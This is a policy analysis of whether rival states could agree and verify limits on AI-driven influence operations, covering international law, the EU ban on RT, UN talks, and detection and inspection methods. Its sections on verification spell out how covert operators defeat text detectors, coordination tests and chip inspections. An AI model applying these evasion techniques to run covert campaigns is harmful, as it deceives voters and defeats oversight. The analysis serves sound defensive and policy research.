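The classification determines how the target may respond. If Southland can trace an unlawful intervention to Northland, it may take countermeasures, which are acts that would normally break its own obligations to Northland. If the campaign was lawful, Southland may only take unfriendly but legal steps, such as expelling diplomats. Even if the campaign was too mild to be intervention, Southland could complain that it violated Southland's sovereignty. Austria and some other states think such a violation is possible, but Britain does not accept that sovereignty is a separate rule of this kind.

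### War propaganda

In 1947 the Soviet Union asked the UN General Assembly to condemn war propaganda, particularly in the United States, Turkey and Greece, and to have governments make it a crime. The Assembly dropped the references to specific countries and the call for criminal penalties. On 3 November it unanimously adopted Resolution 110, which condemned propaganda "designed or likely to provoke or encourage" a threat to the peace or an act of aggression. The Assembly also asked governments to promote friendly relations, but only as far as their constitutions allowed.

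Article 20 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights later turned this recommendation into a treaty obligation. Each party must prohibit by law any propaganda for war, and any advocacy of national, racial or religious hatred that incites discrimination, hostility or violence. In 1983 the UN committee that monitors the Covenant said that the article applies whether the propaganda has aims at home or abroad, and that governments should refrain from such propaganda themselves. The article does not cover advocacy of self-defence.

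Many Western states joined the Covenant but made reservations to Article 20. Denmark had voted against the ban on war propaganda in 1961 because of its effect on free expression, and it exempted itself from the ban when it ratified. Finland, Iceland, the Netherlands, Norway and Sweden also exempted themselves. Britain, Australia and New Zealand reserved the right not to pass further laws on the subject. The United States ratified in 1992 on the condition that Article 20 would not require it to restrict speech its constitution protects.

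The Soviet Union made no reservation to the article, and Russia's criminal code still punishes public calls for a war of aggression. Russian state television nevertheless promoted the invasion of Ukraine, which President Putin justified as self-defence. Almost any government that starts a war can make the same claim, and its own prosecutors decide whether to accept it. China signed the Covenant in 1998 but has not ratified it.

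Even without these gaps, Article 20 would cover few AI operations. The Chinese posts about American data centres and tariffs, for example, had nothing to do with war.

### Incitement to genocide and the RTLM case

The law is firmest on incitement to genocide, which the Genocide Convention of 1948 makes a crime. During the Rwandan genocide of 1994, the private station Radio Télévision Libre des Mille Collines (RTLM) urged its listeners to kill Tutsis and sometimes named people to look for. In 2003, a UN tribunal convicted Ferdinand Nahimana, one of the station's founders. In 2007, appeal judges overturned some of his convictions but upheld the one for direct and public incitement to genocide, because he had failed to prevent or punish the RTLM staff's broadcasts. They set his sentence at 30 years.

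The judges counted only broadcasts after 6 April 1994, when the president's plane was shot down and the killing began. RTLM had stirred up ethnic hatred for months beforehand, but the judges found no proof that the earlier programmes directly called for genocide. Propaganda that only makes people more willing to answer such a call therefore falls outside the crime of incitement to genocide.

The tribunal also acted years too late to protect anyone. During the killing, American officials considered jamming RTLM from an aircraft. A Pentagon memorandum of 5 May 1994 advised against it as ineffective and expensive, at about $8,500 per flight hour. Officials also worried about breaking international broadcasting agreements meant to protect listeners, and that worry helped keep the genocidal station on the air.

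A government that used AI accounts to call for genocide abroad would break international law, and the officials responsible could face trial, but very few influence operations call for genocide.

### Rules on "information security"

Russia, China and several of their neighbours want the law to cover much more. In June 2009 the six members of the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation, a security group led by China and Russia, signed a binding treaty on international information security. The other four members were Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Tajikistan and Uzbekistan. The treaty mainly commits the parties to cooperate against a list of threats. Some of these, such as computer crime, would worry any government, but the list also includes the spread of information harmful to other states' political and social systems and their "spiritual, moral and cultural environment". An annex defines information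 war to include the mass psychological manipulation of a population to destabilise society and the state.

The same governments then took a version of these ideas to the UN. In September 2011 China, Russia, Tajikistan and Uzbekistan proposed a voluntary code of conduct. Under it, states would cooperate to curb information that incites terrorism, secession or extremism, or that undermines other countries' stability or their spiritual and cultural environment. Western governments objected, and in January 2015 all six members of the organisation submitted a revised code. It dropped the reference to the spiritual and cultural environment and acknowledged that people have the same rights online as offline. It added a promise not to use information technology to interfere in other states' internal affairs or undermine their stability. The General Assembly adopted neither version.

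Western governments have argued instead that existing international law already applies online and that voluntary norms can fill the gaps. In 2015 experts from 20 countries, including the United States, China and Russia, agreed on eleven norms at the UN. These mostly concern attacks on computer systems, such as damaging another state's critical infrastructure, and none forbids propaganda. In 2021 a larger group, which also included all three countries, reported a "worrying increase" in covert information campaigns by states to influence other states' processes and stability. The report described these campaigns as a threat, but the group did not agree on a norm against them.

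### Would such rules license censorship?

The objection to "information security" is that its definitions cover true information. Under the 2009 agreement, an accurate documentary about corruption could count as harming a country's political system. Governments would also have to help one another suppress this material, so a state that signed such a code could expect requests to silence exiled journalists on its territory. The term "extremism" is no clearer. In 2017 Russia's Supreme Court banned the Jehovah's Witnesses as an extremist organisation. In March 2022 Russia introduced prison terms of up to 15 years for spreading "false information" about its army.

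Defenders of such rules can reply that democracies fear much the same harm. The Council of Europe study describes foreign operations that erode public trust, exploit social divisions and weaken social cohesion. These phrases would fit in the 2009 agreement. The study also insists on free expression and the rule of law, which makes a large difference in practice, but it describes the harm almost as broadly as the agreement does.

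The more convincing reply is that a limit on what a government does abroad need not restrict what anyone else says. The 2015 code's promise not to interfere in other states is such a limit, because a government could keep it by controlling its own agencies. But the code does not define interference, so Russia could use the promise against a publicly funded foreign broadcaster that reports the news accurately. The code also asks states to cooperate in curbing "extremism". A narrower promise would avoid both problems, but nobody has yet persuaded Russia or China to separate it from the rest of the code.

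European officials have another answer to the charge of censorship. According to the study, foreign information manipulation is not a legitimate exercise of human rights, so setting free expression against action to stop it is a "false dichotomy". This argument is right about governments, which have no human right to run fake accounts in another country. It is less persuasive about everyone else involved, because citizens who repeat a foreign government's message have rights, as do the people who want to hear it. The argument also applies only after someone has decided that an operation is manipulation, which is usually what the two sides disagree about.

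### The European ban on RT and Sputnik

On 1 March 2022, a few days after Russia invaded Ukraine, the European Union's member governments banned the distribution of Sputnik and of RT's English, British, German, French and Spanish channels on cable, satellite and the internet. The ban applied to everything these outlets produced, including accurate news and programmes that had nothing to do with the war.

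RT's French subsidiary challenged the ban in the EU's General Court, which upheld it on 27 July 2022. The judges accepted that the ban restricted freedom of expression, but found that it had a legal basis and served the legitimate aims of protecting public order in the EU from a systematic propaganda campaign and putting pressure on Russia to end the war. They considered it proportionate because it was temporary and reversible, and because RT France's staff could still do other work, such as research and interviews.

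The judges also relied on Article 20 of the Covenant. In their view, propaganda for war includes continuous, concerted statements in favour of an ongoing unlawful war, especially from an outlet the aggressor controls. Several EU countries, including Denmark, Sweden and the Netherlands, had exempted themselves from that part of the article, but the ban still applied there because it was EU law.

The RT case weakens any claim that open societies never block foreign media. Their practice still differs from Russia's, because the EU governments acted during a war of aggression, had to give reasons and defended the ban before independent judges, and RT's journalists did not go to prison. But the governments made the decision themselves, when independent media regulators normally decide whether to suspend a channel. The ban was also described as temporary but was still in force four years later.

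Russia responded in kind, blocking the websites of the BBC's Russian service, Deutsche Welle and Radio Liberty on 4 March 2022. When the EU banned four more outlets in May 2024, Russia blocked 81 European ones the next month. Russians had much more to lose than Europeans, because independent news inside Russia had almost disappeared.

### European treaties on AI and manipulation

The first binding international treaty on AI is the Council of Europe's convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law, which opened for signature in September 2024. Article 5 seems to cover influence operations. *Protecting democracy from disruptions caused by artificial intelligence* (Bergamini, 2026), a report for the Council's Parliamentary Assembly, quotes the duty to ensure that AI systems do not undermine "the integrity, independence and effectiveness of democratic institutions and processes".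 A second duty is to protect people's ability to form opinions freely.

However, the convention excludes national defence, and a party does not have to apply it to activities that protect its national security interests. Northland could claim the national security exemption for its 5,000 personas because its intelligence service runs them. That exemption requires the activities to respect international law and the party's own democratic institutions, so Northland could not use the personas to interfere in its own elections. Only existing law would protect Southland's elections, so the dispute would again depend on whether the operation was coercive.

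Hoxtell (2025), in *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation*, expects the convention to have limited effect because of this exemption and another for most private companies. The United States and the European Commission dominated the negotiations. The Americans wanted to avoid direct rules for companies, and the Europeans already had stricter rules and cared more about attracting many members. China took no part. In June 2026 the convention had not yet entered into force, and Bergamini's report recommended that governments consider regulating AI for national security and defence as well.

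The Council of Europe may also write a treaty on influence operations themselves. In March 2026 its secretariat said it preferred a framework convention, which sets out general duties and leaves much of the detail to each party. Any criminal offences would be optional and a last resort. In May ministers from member countries asked for proposals to negotiate "an appropriate legal instrument". The Secretary General's report, *The New Democratic Pact for Europe* (2026), promises to protect democratic choice "without policing speech".

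Within weeks, governments disagreed over what form the instrument should take. The Council of Europe's *List of Decisions* (2026), from a June meeting on criminal law, records that Moldova wanted a framework convention and Austria a binding text. Germany wanted only a recommendation and no new crimes, and France thought a recommendation would be the right form if the text dealt with criminal law.

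The definition could cause as much trouble as the legal form. Kanstinger (2026), in *Committee of Ministers Give Green Light to CoE Action on Information Manipulation*, summarises the target as "covert, coordinated, or deceptive activities" by foreign actors that aim to undermine democratic debate, trust and elections. Because of the "or", a coordinated campaign could qualify even if it was honest and named its sponsor. A foreign environmental group that openly attacked a government's record might have to argue that it was not trying to undermine democratic trust.

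The proposed instrument would do little to restrain Russia, the state that most worries its supporters. Russia has been outside the Council of Europe since March 2022 and is unlikely to join. The study recommends focusing on resilience, shared practice and cooperation between governments, so the instrument would probably be a pact to defend against influence operations. The parties could also promise not to run such operations themselves, but this is not the instrument's main purpose.

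### AI at the United Nations

The UN's discussions of AI include Russia, China and the United States, but have so far dealt with influence operations only in passing. The first Global Dialogue on AI Governance met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. According to Global Issues' *From AI to ‘killer robots’* (2026), Secretary-General António Guterres used it to call for common ways of testing AI systems and assigning responsibility for them. *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI* (Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues, 2026) lists the initiatives he announced there: a child safety pledge, a fund, a network to help countries build AI skills and a scheme for disclosing AI's environmental effects. The next session is due in New York in May 2027.

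On 23 September the Security Council held its first meeting specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), from New York University's Center on International Cooperation, describes the American and Chinese positions there as opposite. The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, warned that dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". The two countries had nevertheless reached a narrow deal on AI incidents, which suggests that the United States objects more to giving the UN authority than to negotiating with China.

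Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reports that Secretary-General Guterres told a Security Council debate on 24 November that AI had "turbocharged the spread of falsehoods" and that parties who cannot agree on what is real cannot agree on peace. As remedies, he proposed dialogue in person and detection of disinformation campaigns by technology companies. He also called for common methods to verify AI risks and for independent oversight, but linked these to advanced AI systems in general. In Xinhua's account, he did not ask governments to stop running disinformation campaigns.

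Talks on AI weapons are much further along. Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than ten years, according to *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, 2026), a chapter in the yearbook of a Swedish peace research institute. The current group of experts had until the end of 2026 to reach consensus on elements of an agreement, without deciding in advance whether it would be binding.

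The group met in Geneva in early September. According to a Washington Post report relayed by the Ukrainian outlet NV in *U.S. and Russia remove ethical safeguards from draft U.N. agreement* (2026), American and Russian diplomats spent about 15 hours cutting the draft in a closed session. They reportedly removed requirements that weapons be "predictable" and "reliable", that users consider ethics, and that a human check AI-identified targets before a strike. The Post relied on documents and three sources, and neither government answered its questions.

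If the report is accurate, two hostile governments pushed for the same outcome because both wanted to keep their military freedom. They might do the same with a text on influence operations, which intelligence agencies value partly for their deniability. Under a consensus rule, either government could block the text. A majority in the General Assembly could adopt it despite their objections, as a majority did in 1982 with a text on satellite television that the United States and other Western countries opposed, but the new text would not bind either government.

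### What Washington, Beijing and Moscow want

The United States has moved away from joint action against influence operations. In April 2025 the State Department closed its office for countering foreign information manipulation. Secretary of State Marco Rubio accused the office of censoring Americans. Later that year the department ended agreements with European and African governments on exposing influence operations. In January 2026 the United States announced that it would leave a centre in Helsinki that helps governments deal with disinformation and other covert pressure.

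Vice President JD Vance had explained the thinking in Munich in February 2025, two months after Romania's constitutional court annulled the first round of a presidential election, citing foreign interference. He argued that a democracy was not very strong if a few hundred thousand dollars of foreign advertising could destroy it. This is a serious argument for trusting voters, although it assumes that they can find out who is paying. It also leaves little reason to negotiate a limit, because on this view the main danger is that governments will overreact.

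China's published position is broad. Its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 opposes using AI to manipulate public opinion, spread disinformation or interfere in other countries' internal affairs and social order. In 2021, according to the CCDCOE compilation, China told the UN that no state should use information technology to help separatists undermine another country's stability. That would presumably cover foreign support for Tibetan or Uyghur campaigners. China's position would also forbid the covert campaigns against Japan's prime minister and American data centres that OpenAI has since traced to people linked to China.

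Russia still wants a binding UN convention on information security and circulated an updated outline in 2023 with Belarus, North Korea, Nicaragua and Syria. In September 2020 Putin proposed a simpler arrangement with the United States, in which each country would guarantee not to interfere in the other's internal affairs, including elections. The United States did not accept. Its intelligence agencies had concluded that Putin ordered an influence campaign during the 2016 US election. Russia has always denied this, so its guarantee would not make clear what it would stop doing.

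## Could anyone check compliance with a limit on AI influence operations?

Investigators can catch some AI influence operations, but no available method could show that a state isn't running one. Evidence may turn up in the text, the accounts that spread it, an AI company's records, the computers that ran the model, or the people and budgets behind the operation. The best evidence usually comes from company records and insiders, but outsiders rarely have access to either. Researchers have developed detailed plans for inspecting computing hardware, but these inspections would help least, because a million AI conversations need very little computing power.

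Suppose Northland and Southland have promised not to use AI covertly on each other's voters, and Southland suspects Northland of running the 5,000 personas from the earlier example. Southland has to prove that AI wrote the messages, that the accounts are working together, and that Northland's government ordered the operation. Proving one of these does not prove the others. A post that shows signs of AI writing may come from a Southlander who asked a chatbot to tidy it up, and accounts that post the same slogan on the same morning may belong to union members. Even a proven network of AI accounts may belong to an advertising agency or a rich enthusiast rather than Northland's government.

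### The text

Anyone who can read the posts can test them for AI writing, and the tests have improved quickly. *Frontier models need only one text* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) tested AI models and specialised detectors on 36,427 documents. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon caught 97% of the texts written entirely by AI and wrongly flagged one of 9,687 human-written English texts. Pangram 4.1, a commercial detector, also caught 97% and flagged none of the human texts.

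Those documents averaged about 750 words, and social media posts are usually much shorter. Janga and Zhan (2026), in *How Short Is Too Short?*, explain why length matters. Many detectors give each token (a word or part of a word) a score for how machine-like it is, then average the scores. An average of a few tokens varies more by chance than an average of many. Suppose a threshold wrongly flags a share α of human texts that are n₀ tokens long. If the average human score is the same at every length, the share for texts of n tokens is

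1 − Φ(z√(n/n₀)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and z is the value that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability α. A threshold with a 1% error rate at 200 tokens therefore wrongly flags about 5% of human texts at 100 tokens and 12% at 50.

A stricter threshold for short texts brings the false alarm rate back down, but the detector then misses more AI writing. Janga and Zhan tested three open detectors with false alarms held at 5%. The best caught 59% of AI passages at 200 tokens and 11% at 10 tokens. They also show that the length of text a detector needs grows with the inverse square of the gap between human and machine scores, so a new model that halves the gap quadruples the length needed. Their detectors were simpler than Pangram, but *SnapJudge* (2026), a study of mathematical writing, also found Pangram 4 "especially weak on short passages."

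Detectors are also weaker in languages other than English, which matters for operations aimed at foreigners. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026), Pangram 4 caught about 71% of machine-written texts in a non-English test set. An operator can have people rewrite AI drafts. When people retold a model's stories in their own words, Claude Fable 5.2 identified the ideas as AI-made in 98% of cases, but Gemini 4 Argon did so in only 30%.

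Text can sometimes show which company's model wrote it. Desai and colleagues found that Claude Opus 5.5 named the right developer for 98% of texts from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google models. For eight other developers, the tested models were right at most 35% of the time, and they usually mistook Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, for Claude. An operator using Kimi could therefore lead investigators to the wrong company, and even identifying the right company would not identify the customer.

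To avoid guessing which content is AI-made, governments can require AI companies to mark what their models produce. The EU's AI Act has done so since 2 August 2026, with a grace period until 2 December for systems already on the market. The European Commission's voluntary *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* explains the Act's two binding duties. Providers must mark AI output, and those who publish deepfakes, or AI text that informs people about matters of public interest, must label it.

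A mark is good evidence that AI made something, but the lack of one doesn't show that a person made it. A covert operator has no reason to label its posts and can run an open-weight model without any marking software. Text is especially hard to mark because the mark is often a statistical preference for certain words, which paraphrasing weakens and which is hard to detect in a short post. Provenance marks are more useful to honest publishers, such as a newspaper that wants to prove a photograph is its own.

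### The accounts

An account's activity may reveal an influence operation even if its text doesn't. *Beyond Content* (2026) reviews research suggesting that the timing and structure of that activity are steadier clues than what the account posts. In *TeleTwin*, Antonakaki and Ioannidis (2026) tested several kinds of clues. They collected about a million messages from 195 public Telegram channels that covered the wars in Gaza and Iran. They added AI-written campaigns of 5 to 20 channels, which mixed invented stories with ordinary posts. Because they had planted the campaigns, they knew which channels a detector should find.

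| What the detector looked for | When it worked | What defeated it |
|---|---|---|
| The same text within an hour | The channels copied one another | Each channel wrote its own paraphrase |
| The same link within an hour | The posts shared a link | The campaign left out links |
| Posts at the same moment | The channels posted within five minutes of each other | The channels spread their posts over six hours |
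| Similar wording | The stories contained distinctive names | Small campaigns and vague stories weakened it |
| Similar meaning, even across languages | Each channel posted four campaign messages a day | Each channel posted only one a day |

An operator with an AI model can paraphrase, stagger posts and drop links with almost no effort, so the first three tests will catch only careless operators. The meaning test is better, but it works poorly on quiet campaigns. When each channel posted one vague campaign message a day, an analyst checking the ten most suspicious channels would have found at most one that belonged to the campaign.

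Loosening the test to catch 80% of the channels in one quiet campaign also flagged 17% of ordinary channels. It wrongly flagged 27% of channels aligned with Iran, 2% of Palestinian and Arab channels, and no Israeli channels. During the June 2025 war, however, the wording test wrongly flagged five of the eight Israeli channels. The numbers are small, but they show that a detector can wrongly flag one political group more than others without anyone intending it. Channels that relay the same news agencies or repeat the same official line look much like a campaign.

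A successful campaign may be harder to separate from its audience. In a simulated version of the network, ordinary channels picked up the campaign's stories, and the detectors then flagged some of those channels as part of the campaign. The simulation is weak evidence about real platforms, because its AI-written background text was about 40 times more uniform than real Telegram and no detector worked in it. But real platforms may also become more uniform as more people write with AI.

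### Illustration: false alarms among a million accounts

Even an accurate detector can produce mostly false alarms when it searches for something rare. Suppose a state runs 1,000 of a platform's 1,000,000 accounts. A detector that catches 90% of the state's accounts and wrongly flags 1% of the rest would flag 900 state accounts and 9,990 others.

- It correctly flags 900 of the 1,000 state-run accounts.
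- It wrongly flags 1% of the other 999,000 accounts, which is 9,990.

Only about 8% of the 10,890 flagged accounts are state-run. The false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.09% for even half of them to be state-run. The best AI-text detectors have achieved lower rates than that on long English documents, but they detect AI writing, not state control. Many of the 999,000 other users also write with AI, and a perfect AI-text detector would flag all of those users too.

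If a second test of the same quality made mistakes that were independent of the first test's, it would leave 810 state-run accounts and about 100 others flagged. Such independence is unlikely in practice. In the Telegram data, for example, the wording and meaning tests both wrongly flagged many channels that relay other people's news.

### What platforms can add

Platforms can narrow the list because they see data the public can't, including login times, devices, internet addresses and sometimes payments. If 900 flagged accounts use the same few phones, they probably have one operator, but this doesn't show who employs the operator. Platforms see less in private chats, where Northland's personas would be talking to voters. With end-to-end encryption, a platform may know who is writing to whom but cannot read the messages.

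Outside researchers need the platforms' cooperation, which has become harder to get. In August 2024, Meta closed CrowdTangle, a tool that many used to follow public posts on Facebook and Instagram. Telegram publishes no data on the accounts it takes down, as Antonakaki and Ioannidis point out. The EU's Digital Services Act gives approved researchers a right to request non-public data from the largest platforms to study risks in the EU. In December 2025, the European Commission fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data. Such a law can help independent experts check a platform's claims about coordination, but it doesn't apply to a platform that operates only in Northland.

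### The AI provider's records

If an operator uses a commercial AI service, the provider can see the requests, uploaded files and account details, which can reveal far more than the finished posts. In October 2026, OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* described a Russian operation in Latin America, which the company named "Dark Clark". OpenAI rated it Category Five on the Breakout Scale, the highest rating it had given any operation it had disrupted. The operators used ChatGPT mainly to write internal reports to an unknown superior, and in most cases OpenAI did not see them use it to create campaign material.

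The operation ran a research organisation called the Social Research Center. Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, reports that its local employees apparently did not know about the Russian connection, and that much of its published work was their own research. The internal reports exposed the operation. A detector of AI text would have correctly classified the employees' research as human-written, and the employees could not have told an inspector who was behind the organisation.

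Text can also lead a provider to the rest of an operation. OpenAI, for example, uncovered the fake Israeli think tank after it began investigating AI-generated social media posts.

Provider records can connect a campaign to particular operators, but they rarely prove that a government ordered it. In its report on data centres and tariffs, OpenAI described the accounts as "likely originating from China". This wording is suitably cautious, but knowing the country of origin does not establish who employed the operators.

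Threat reports from AI companies are among the best public evidence on AI influence operations, but they are a poor basis for judging compliance. The companies choose which cases to investigate and publish, and they do not release the full records, so outsiders have to trust their conclusions. Russia or China could easily dismiss a finding by an American company with government contracts. A treaty could let independent auditors examine the records behind each published case. Such audits would make the findings more credible, but they would not help with operations the companies never detected.

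### The computing hardware

The main proposals for verifying AI agreements concern the computers that train and run large models. They are mostly meant to prevent catastrophes, such as AI that helps terrorists build weapons or escapes human control. The proposals make sense for that purpose, because training the most advanced models takes thousands of specialised chips, which a few companies make.

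*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes a scheme in which a state would declare its large data centres and what they have been doing. Inspectors would then need to check that the declared work took place and followed the rules, that it accounts for all the computing in those data centres, and that the state has no hidden data centres.

For example, Northland might declare that 10,000 chips spent three months training a permitted model. Inspectors could rerun randomly chosen parts of the training on a computer that both sides trust and compare the results with Northland's. Power meters could show how heavily the chips had been used. If the declared training used all the available chip time, none would be left for a secret project.

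Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent ways to gather evidence:

- security features inside the chips that record what they do
- devices that intercept data passing between chips
- sensors that measure signs of activity, such as power use
- programmes that protect and reward whistleblowers
- interviews with staff
- national intelligence

They think these could eventually give states real confidence, but that the first three need much more research before inspectors could rely on them. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) addresses one of the missing pieces, a way to record the data that enters and leaves a known group of chips. It does not cover how to find undeclared computers.

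Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, put more weight on simple physical access. Inspectors could visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras to check that none are removed. One of their more promising ideas is to limit how much data can flow between groups of chips. This would keep the chips from being used in a large training run, but they could still generate text efficiently, which is all an influence operation needs.

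Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *Part III*, propose building a secure processor into each AI chip, which could prove what the chip had done or block forbidden uses. To catch tampering at the factory, inspectors might take apart one device in every thousand. They would have a 63% chance of finding at least one compromised device if someone had tampered with 1,000 of them, but only a 0.8% chance if someone had tampered with eight.

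### Illustration: computing for a million conversations

Eight chips would be enough for a large persuasion campaign. Suppose Northland's personas hold a million conversations like those in the British experiments. This calculation estimates the computing needed to write their side:

1. At 6.5 replies per conversation and 294 words per reply, the personas write about 1.9 billion words.
2. Three English words make roughly four tokens, so this is about 2.5 billion tokens.
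3. A model performs about two arithmetic operations per token for each active parameter, meaning each of the trained numbers it uses to produce that token. With 30 billion active parameters, the total is 2 × 30 billion × 2.5 billion, or about 1.5 × 10²⁰ operations.

The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. A million conversations take roughly 1/65,000 of that. The threshold counts training, not use, so the comparison only shows the scale. The estimate also leaves out the computation needed to read the voters' messages, and the model may reread earlier parts of each conversation. Even if this made the total ten times larger, it would be about 1/6,500 of the threshold.

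The H100, a widely used AI chip, can perform up to about 10¹⁵ operations a second. A server with eight H100s, each running at a tenth of that speed, could write the million conversations in about two days. A hundred chips running at the same speed could write a billion in about six months.

### Why inspections would miss it

Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compare eight verification proposals and ask how small a secret facility would have to be for inspectors to miss it. Satellites can usually spot a facility with the power of 10,000 H100s, because its cooling equipment is unusually large for the building. A facility with the power of 1,000 looks much like a hospital or a supermarket. A hundred H100s would fit in a 12-metre shipping container with no distinctive cooling outside. The lowest monitoring threshold in the eight proposals is 16 H100s, so Northland's eight-chip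 server would be exempt.

Baker and colleagues acknowledge this gap. Their proposal covers projects that use thousands of chips for months. They warn that small deployments could fall within the sensors' margin of error, and that whistleblowers and interviews would be less reliable because so few people would be involved. They also note that checking public AI products would not reveal "large AI disinformation farms", which are not open to the public.

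Chip features and interception devices might help check small uses of a company's most advanced models, as long as every copy stays encrypted and runs only on monitored chips. This approach cannot work for an open-weight model, because copies are already on private computers around the world. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) gives the example of the Qwen3.5 models, whose smaller versions circulated from February 2026 with official instructions and compressed copies for running them locally. A government that downloaded one before joining a treaty could keep using it.

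Checks on how models are used, rather than on how developers train them, face the same problem. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) rates twenty ways to monitor, verify or restrict that use. Fifteen rely on technology already in commercial use, but none is adequate against a highly capable state that runs the model itself. Such a state could lie about which model it was using, or retrain the model to remove its built-in restrictions.

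### The people and the money

If a government orders an influence operation, the evidence is most likely to be found among the people who receive the order and in the records of payments to them. Employees, contractors, banks, auditors and intelligence agencies may each see some of it. Quelle and colleagues cite leaked documents suggesting that Russia spends hundreds of millions of dollars a year on digital influence work, and spending on that scale produces contracts and payroll records.

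The Internet Research Agency, a company in St Petersburg that ran fake American accounts, shows how much insiders and financial records can reveal. In 2015 Lyudmila Savchuk, an activist who had taken a job there to expose it, passed internal documents to journalists. In 2018 American prosecutors described the agency's departments and hundreds of employees, and put the monthly budget of the wider project at more than $1.25 million. The money came from companies controlled by Yevgeny Prigozhin, a businessman with close ties to the Kremlin. The prosecutors had names, payments and internal messages, but their indictment did not allege that the Russian government had ordered the work, which is the link that matters most for a treaty.

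Whistleblower programmes are cheap and need no new technology. A treaty could offer insiders rewards, asylum and a secure way to contact investigators. Baker and colleagues warn that success depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are. AI makes a leak less likely on both counts, because a few trusted officers with a good model can do work that once needed a large staff of writers. Employees may also know too little to be useful, as in Latin America. Whistleblowers in authoritarian states risk prison, and relatives who stay behind may be punished too.

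Leaked documents need checking as well. Antoniuk reports that the operators in Latin America used ChatGPT to create fake leaked documents. A hostile government could forge evidence of a violation and send it to the investigators. The investigators would need to check a leaked contract against bank records, or a leaked order against the date new accounts appeared, before relying on either.

Intelligence agencies may be able to intercept a state's order to run an influence operation, but publishing it could reveal how they got it. So they often release only their conclusion, which allies may accept and the accused state will deny.

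### Who could make a finding that others would believe?

Some researchers and companies have suggested an independent body to attribute cyberattacks, and a treaty could create one for influence operations. It would combine evidence from platforms, AI companies and whistleblowers. Its most useful rule might be to report separately on AI authorship, coordination and state control, with its confidence in each. In Northland's case, the body might be nearly certain that AI wrote the messages and that the accounts worked together, but only moderately confident that the government was responsible. Southland could not then present the evidence of AI authorship and coordination as proof that Northland's government was responsible.

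Chemical weapons inspections offer a partial model. In June 2018, despite Russia's opposition, members of the chemical weapons treaty gave its inspectorate the power to identify who had carried out chemical attacks in Syria. In April 2020 the investigators concluded that the Syrian air force had carried out three attacks in March 2017. Syria and Russia rejected the findings, but other governments could judge for themselves from a detailed public account based on laboratory samples, witnesses and flight information.

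A body investigating AI influence operations would have weaker evidence than the monitors who tracked radio jamming during the Cold War. Monitors in several countries could take bearings on the same jammer, but the best evidence against an AI operation may exist only on one company's servers. A state could also run a campaign that was easy to detect and leave phrases in a rival's language in its files, and investigators might then blame the rival. They would need access to original records and the right to publish a finding that the evidence was inconclusive.

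Such a body would be more useful for confirming violations than compliance. If it found nothing in Northland, Northland might be keeping its promise, or its operators might be running an open-weight model and posting without drawing attention.

### Would checking speech require surveillance?

Civil liberties groups could fairly object that a serious search for covert persuasion would require governments to monitor ordinary speech. Investigators would have to collect posts from millions of people to find a few thousand fake ones. In the illustration above, the 9,990 false alarms are real people whom an official might question or a platform might silence. Authoritarian governments would welcome an international duty to look for foreign influence, because they already call many of their critics foreign agents.

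AI has strengthened this objection, because models that recognise AI text can also recognise individual writers. Desai and colleagues gave Claude Fable 5.2 about 15,000 anonymous reviews from a 2020 machine-learning conference, with no internet access and no list of candidates. It named the right reviewer for 55% of them. It also identified the username behind 69% of comments by very active Reddit users. It identified writers with little published work much less often. A government that built an archive of posts to look for foreign bots could also use it to identify anonymous critics, especially those who also publish under their own names.

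Watching how people use AI models would be even more intrusive. Ansari notes that monitoring individual requests affects users' privacy in a way that monitoring training runs does not. People ask chatbots about their health, marriages and politics. A thorough search for private use of open-weight models would also have to cover ordinary computers in homes and offices.

Supporters of verification can reply that a treaty binds governments, so inspectors should examine government budgets, contracts with marketing firms and purchases of accounts, without reading anyone's posts. This would protect speech well, but covert agencies are the part of a government least likely to admit inspectors. A parliamentary committee could instead certify that its own country's agencies were complying, but this would be weak evidence of compliance unless the parliament was independent of the government.

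Researchers can also limit what they collect. Antonakaki and Ioannidis used only public broadcast channels and stored nothing about subscribers. They also reported false alarms separately for each political group, which would help show whether a detector wrongly flagged one side more often. These limits on collection work for large public campaigns, but investigators who follow them will miss persuasion in private conversations.

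AI companies already keep records and search them for misuse, so a treaty might not need to add new surveillance, but it would matter who received the results. OpenAI has said that it shared information about the Russian and Iranian operations with the relevant authorities. If a treaty made such sharing routine, users would need protection against governments that called domestic critics foreign operators. The treaty could require a court order for individual records and limit disclosure to information about the operators, leaving out the people they had targeted.

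The simplest way to protect privacy is to leave small-scale use unchecked. Baker and colleagues suggest that their focus on large-scale computing could be seen as an advantage because it limits the potential for government overreach. But that focus would also let Northland run a million conversations on a single server that inspectors had no right to examine.

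## Which limits might rival states accept and keep?

Rival states are most likely to keep narrow limits that protect something both sides value, such as reliable communication in a nuclear crisis. A ban on hidden state sponsorship would cover far more influence operations, but it would be harder to enforce and would give closed states little of what they want. A general ban on AI propaganda would be too vague to enforce and would give governments a new legal argument for censorship.

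### When is a promise worth keeping?

Suppose Northland and Southland have promised not to run covert AI campaigns against each other. Let g be what Northland would gain by cheating once, p the chance that Southland would catch it, and L the value to Northland of Southland's continued cooperation, which it would lose if caught. Northland does better to keep its promise if

g < pL.

If g is 2 and L is 10, p has to be above 0.2. If L is 3, p has to be above 0.67.

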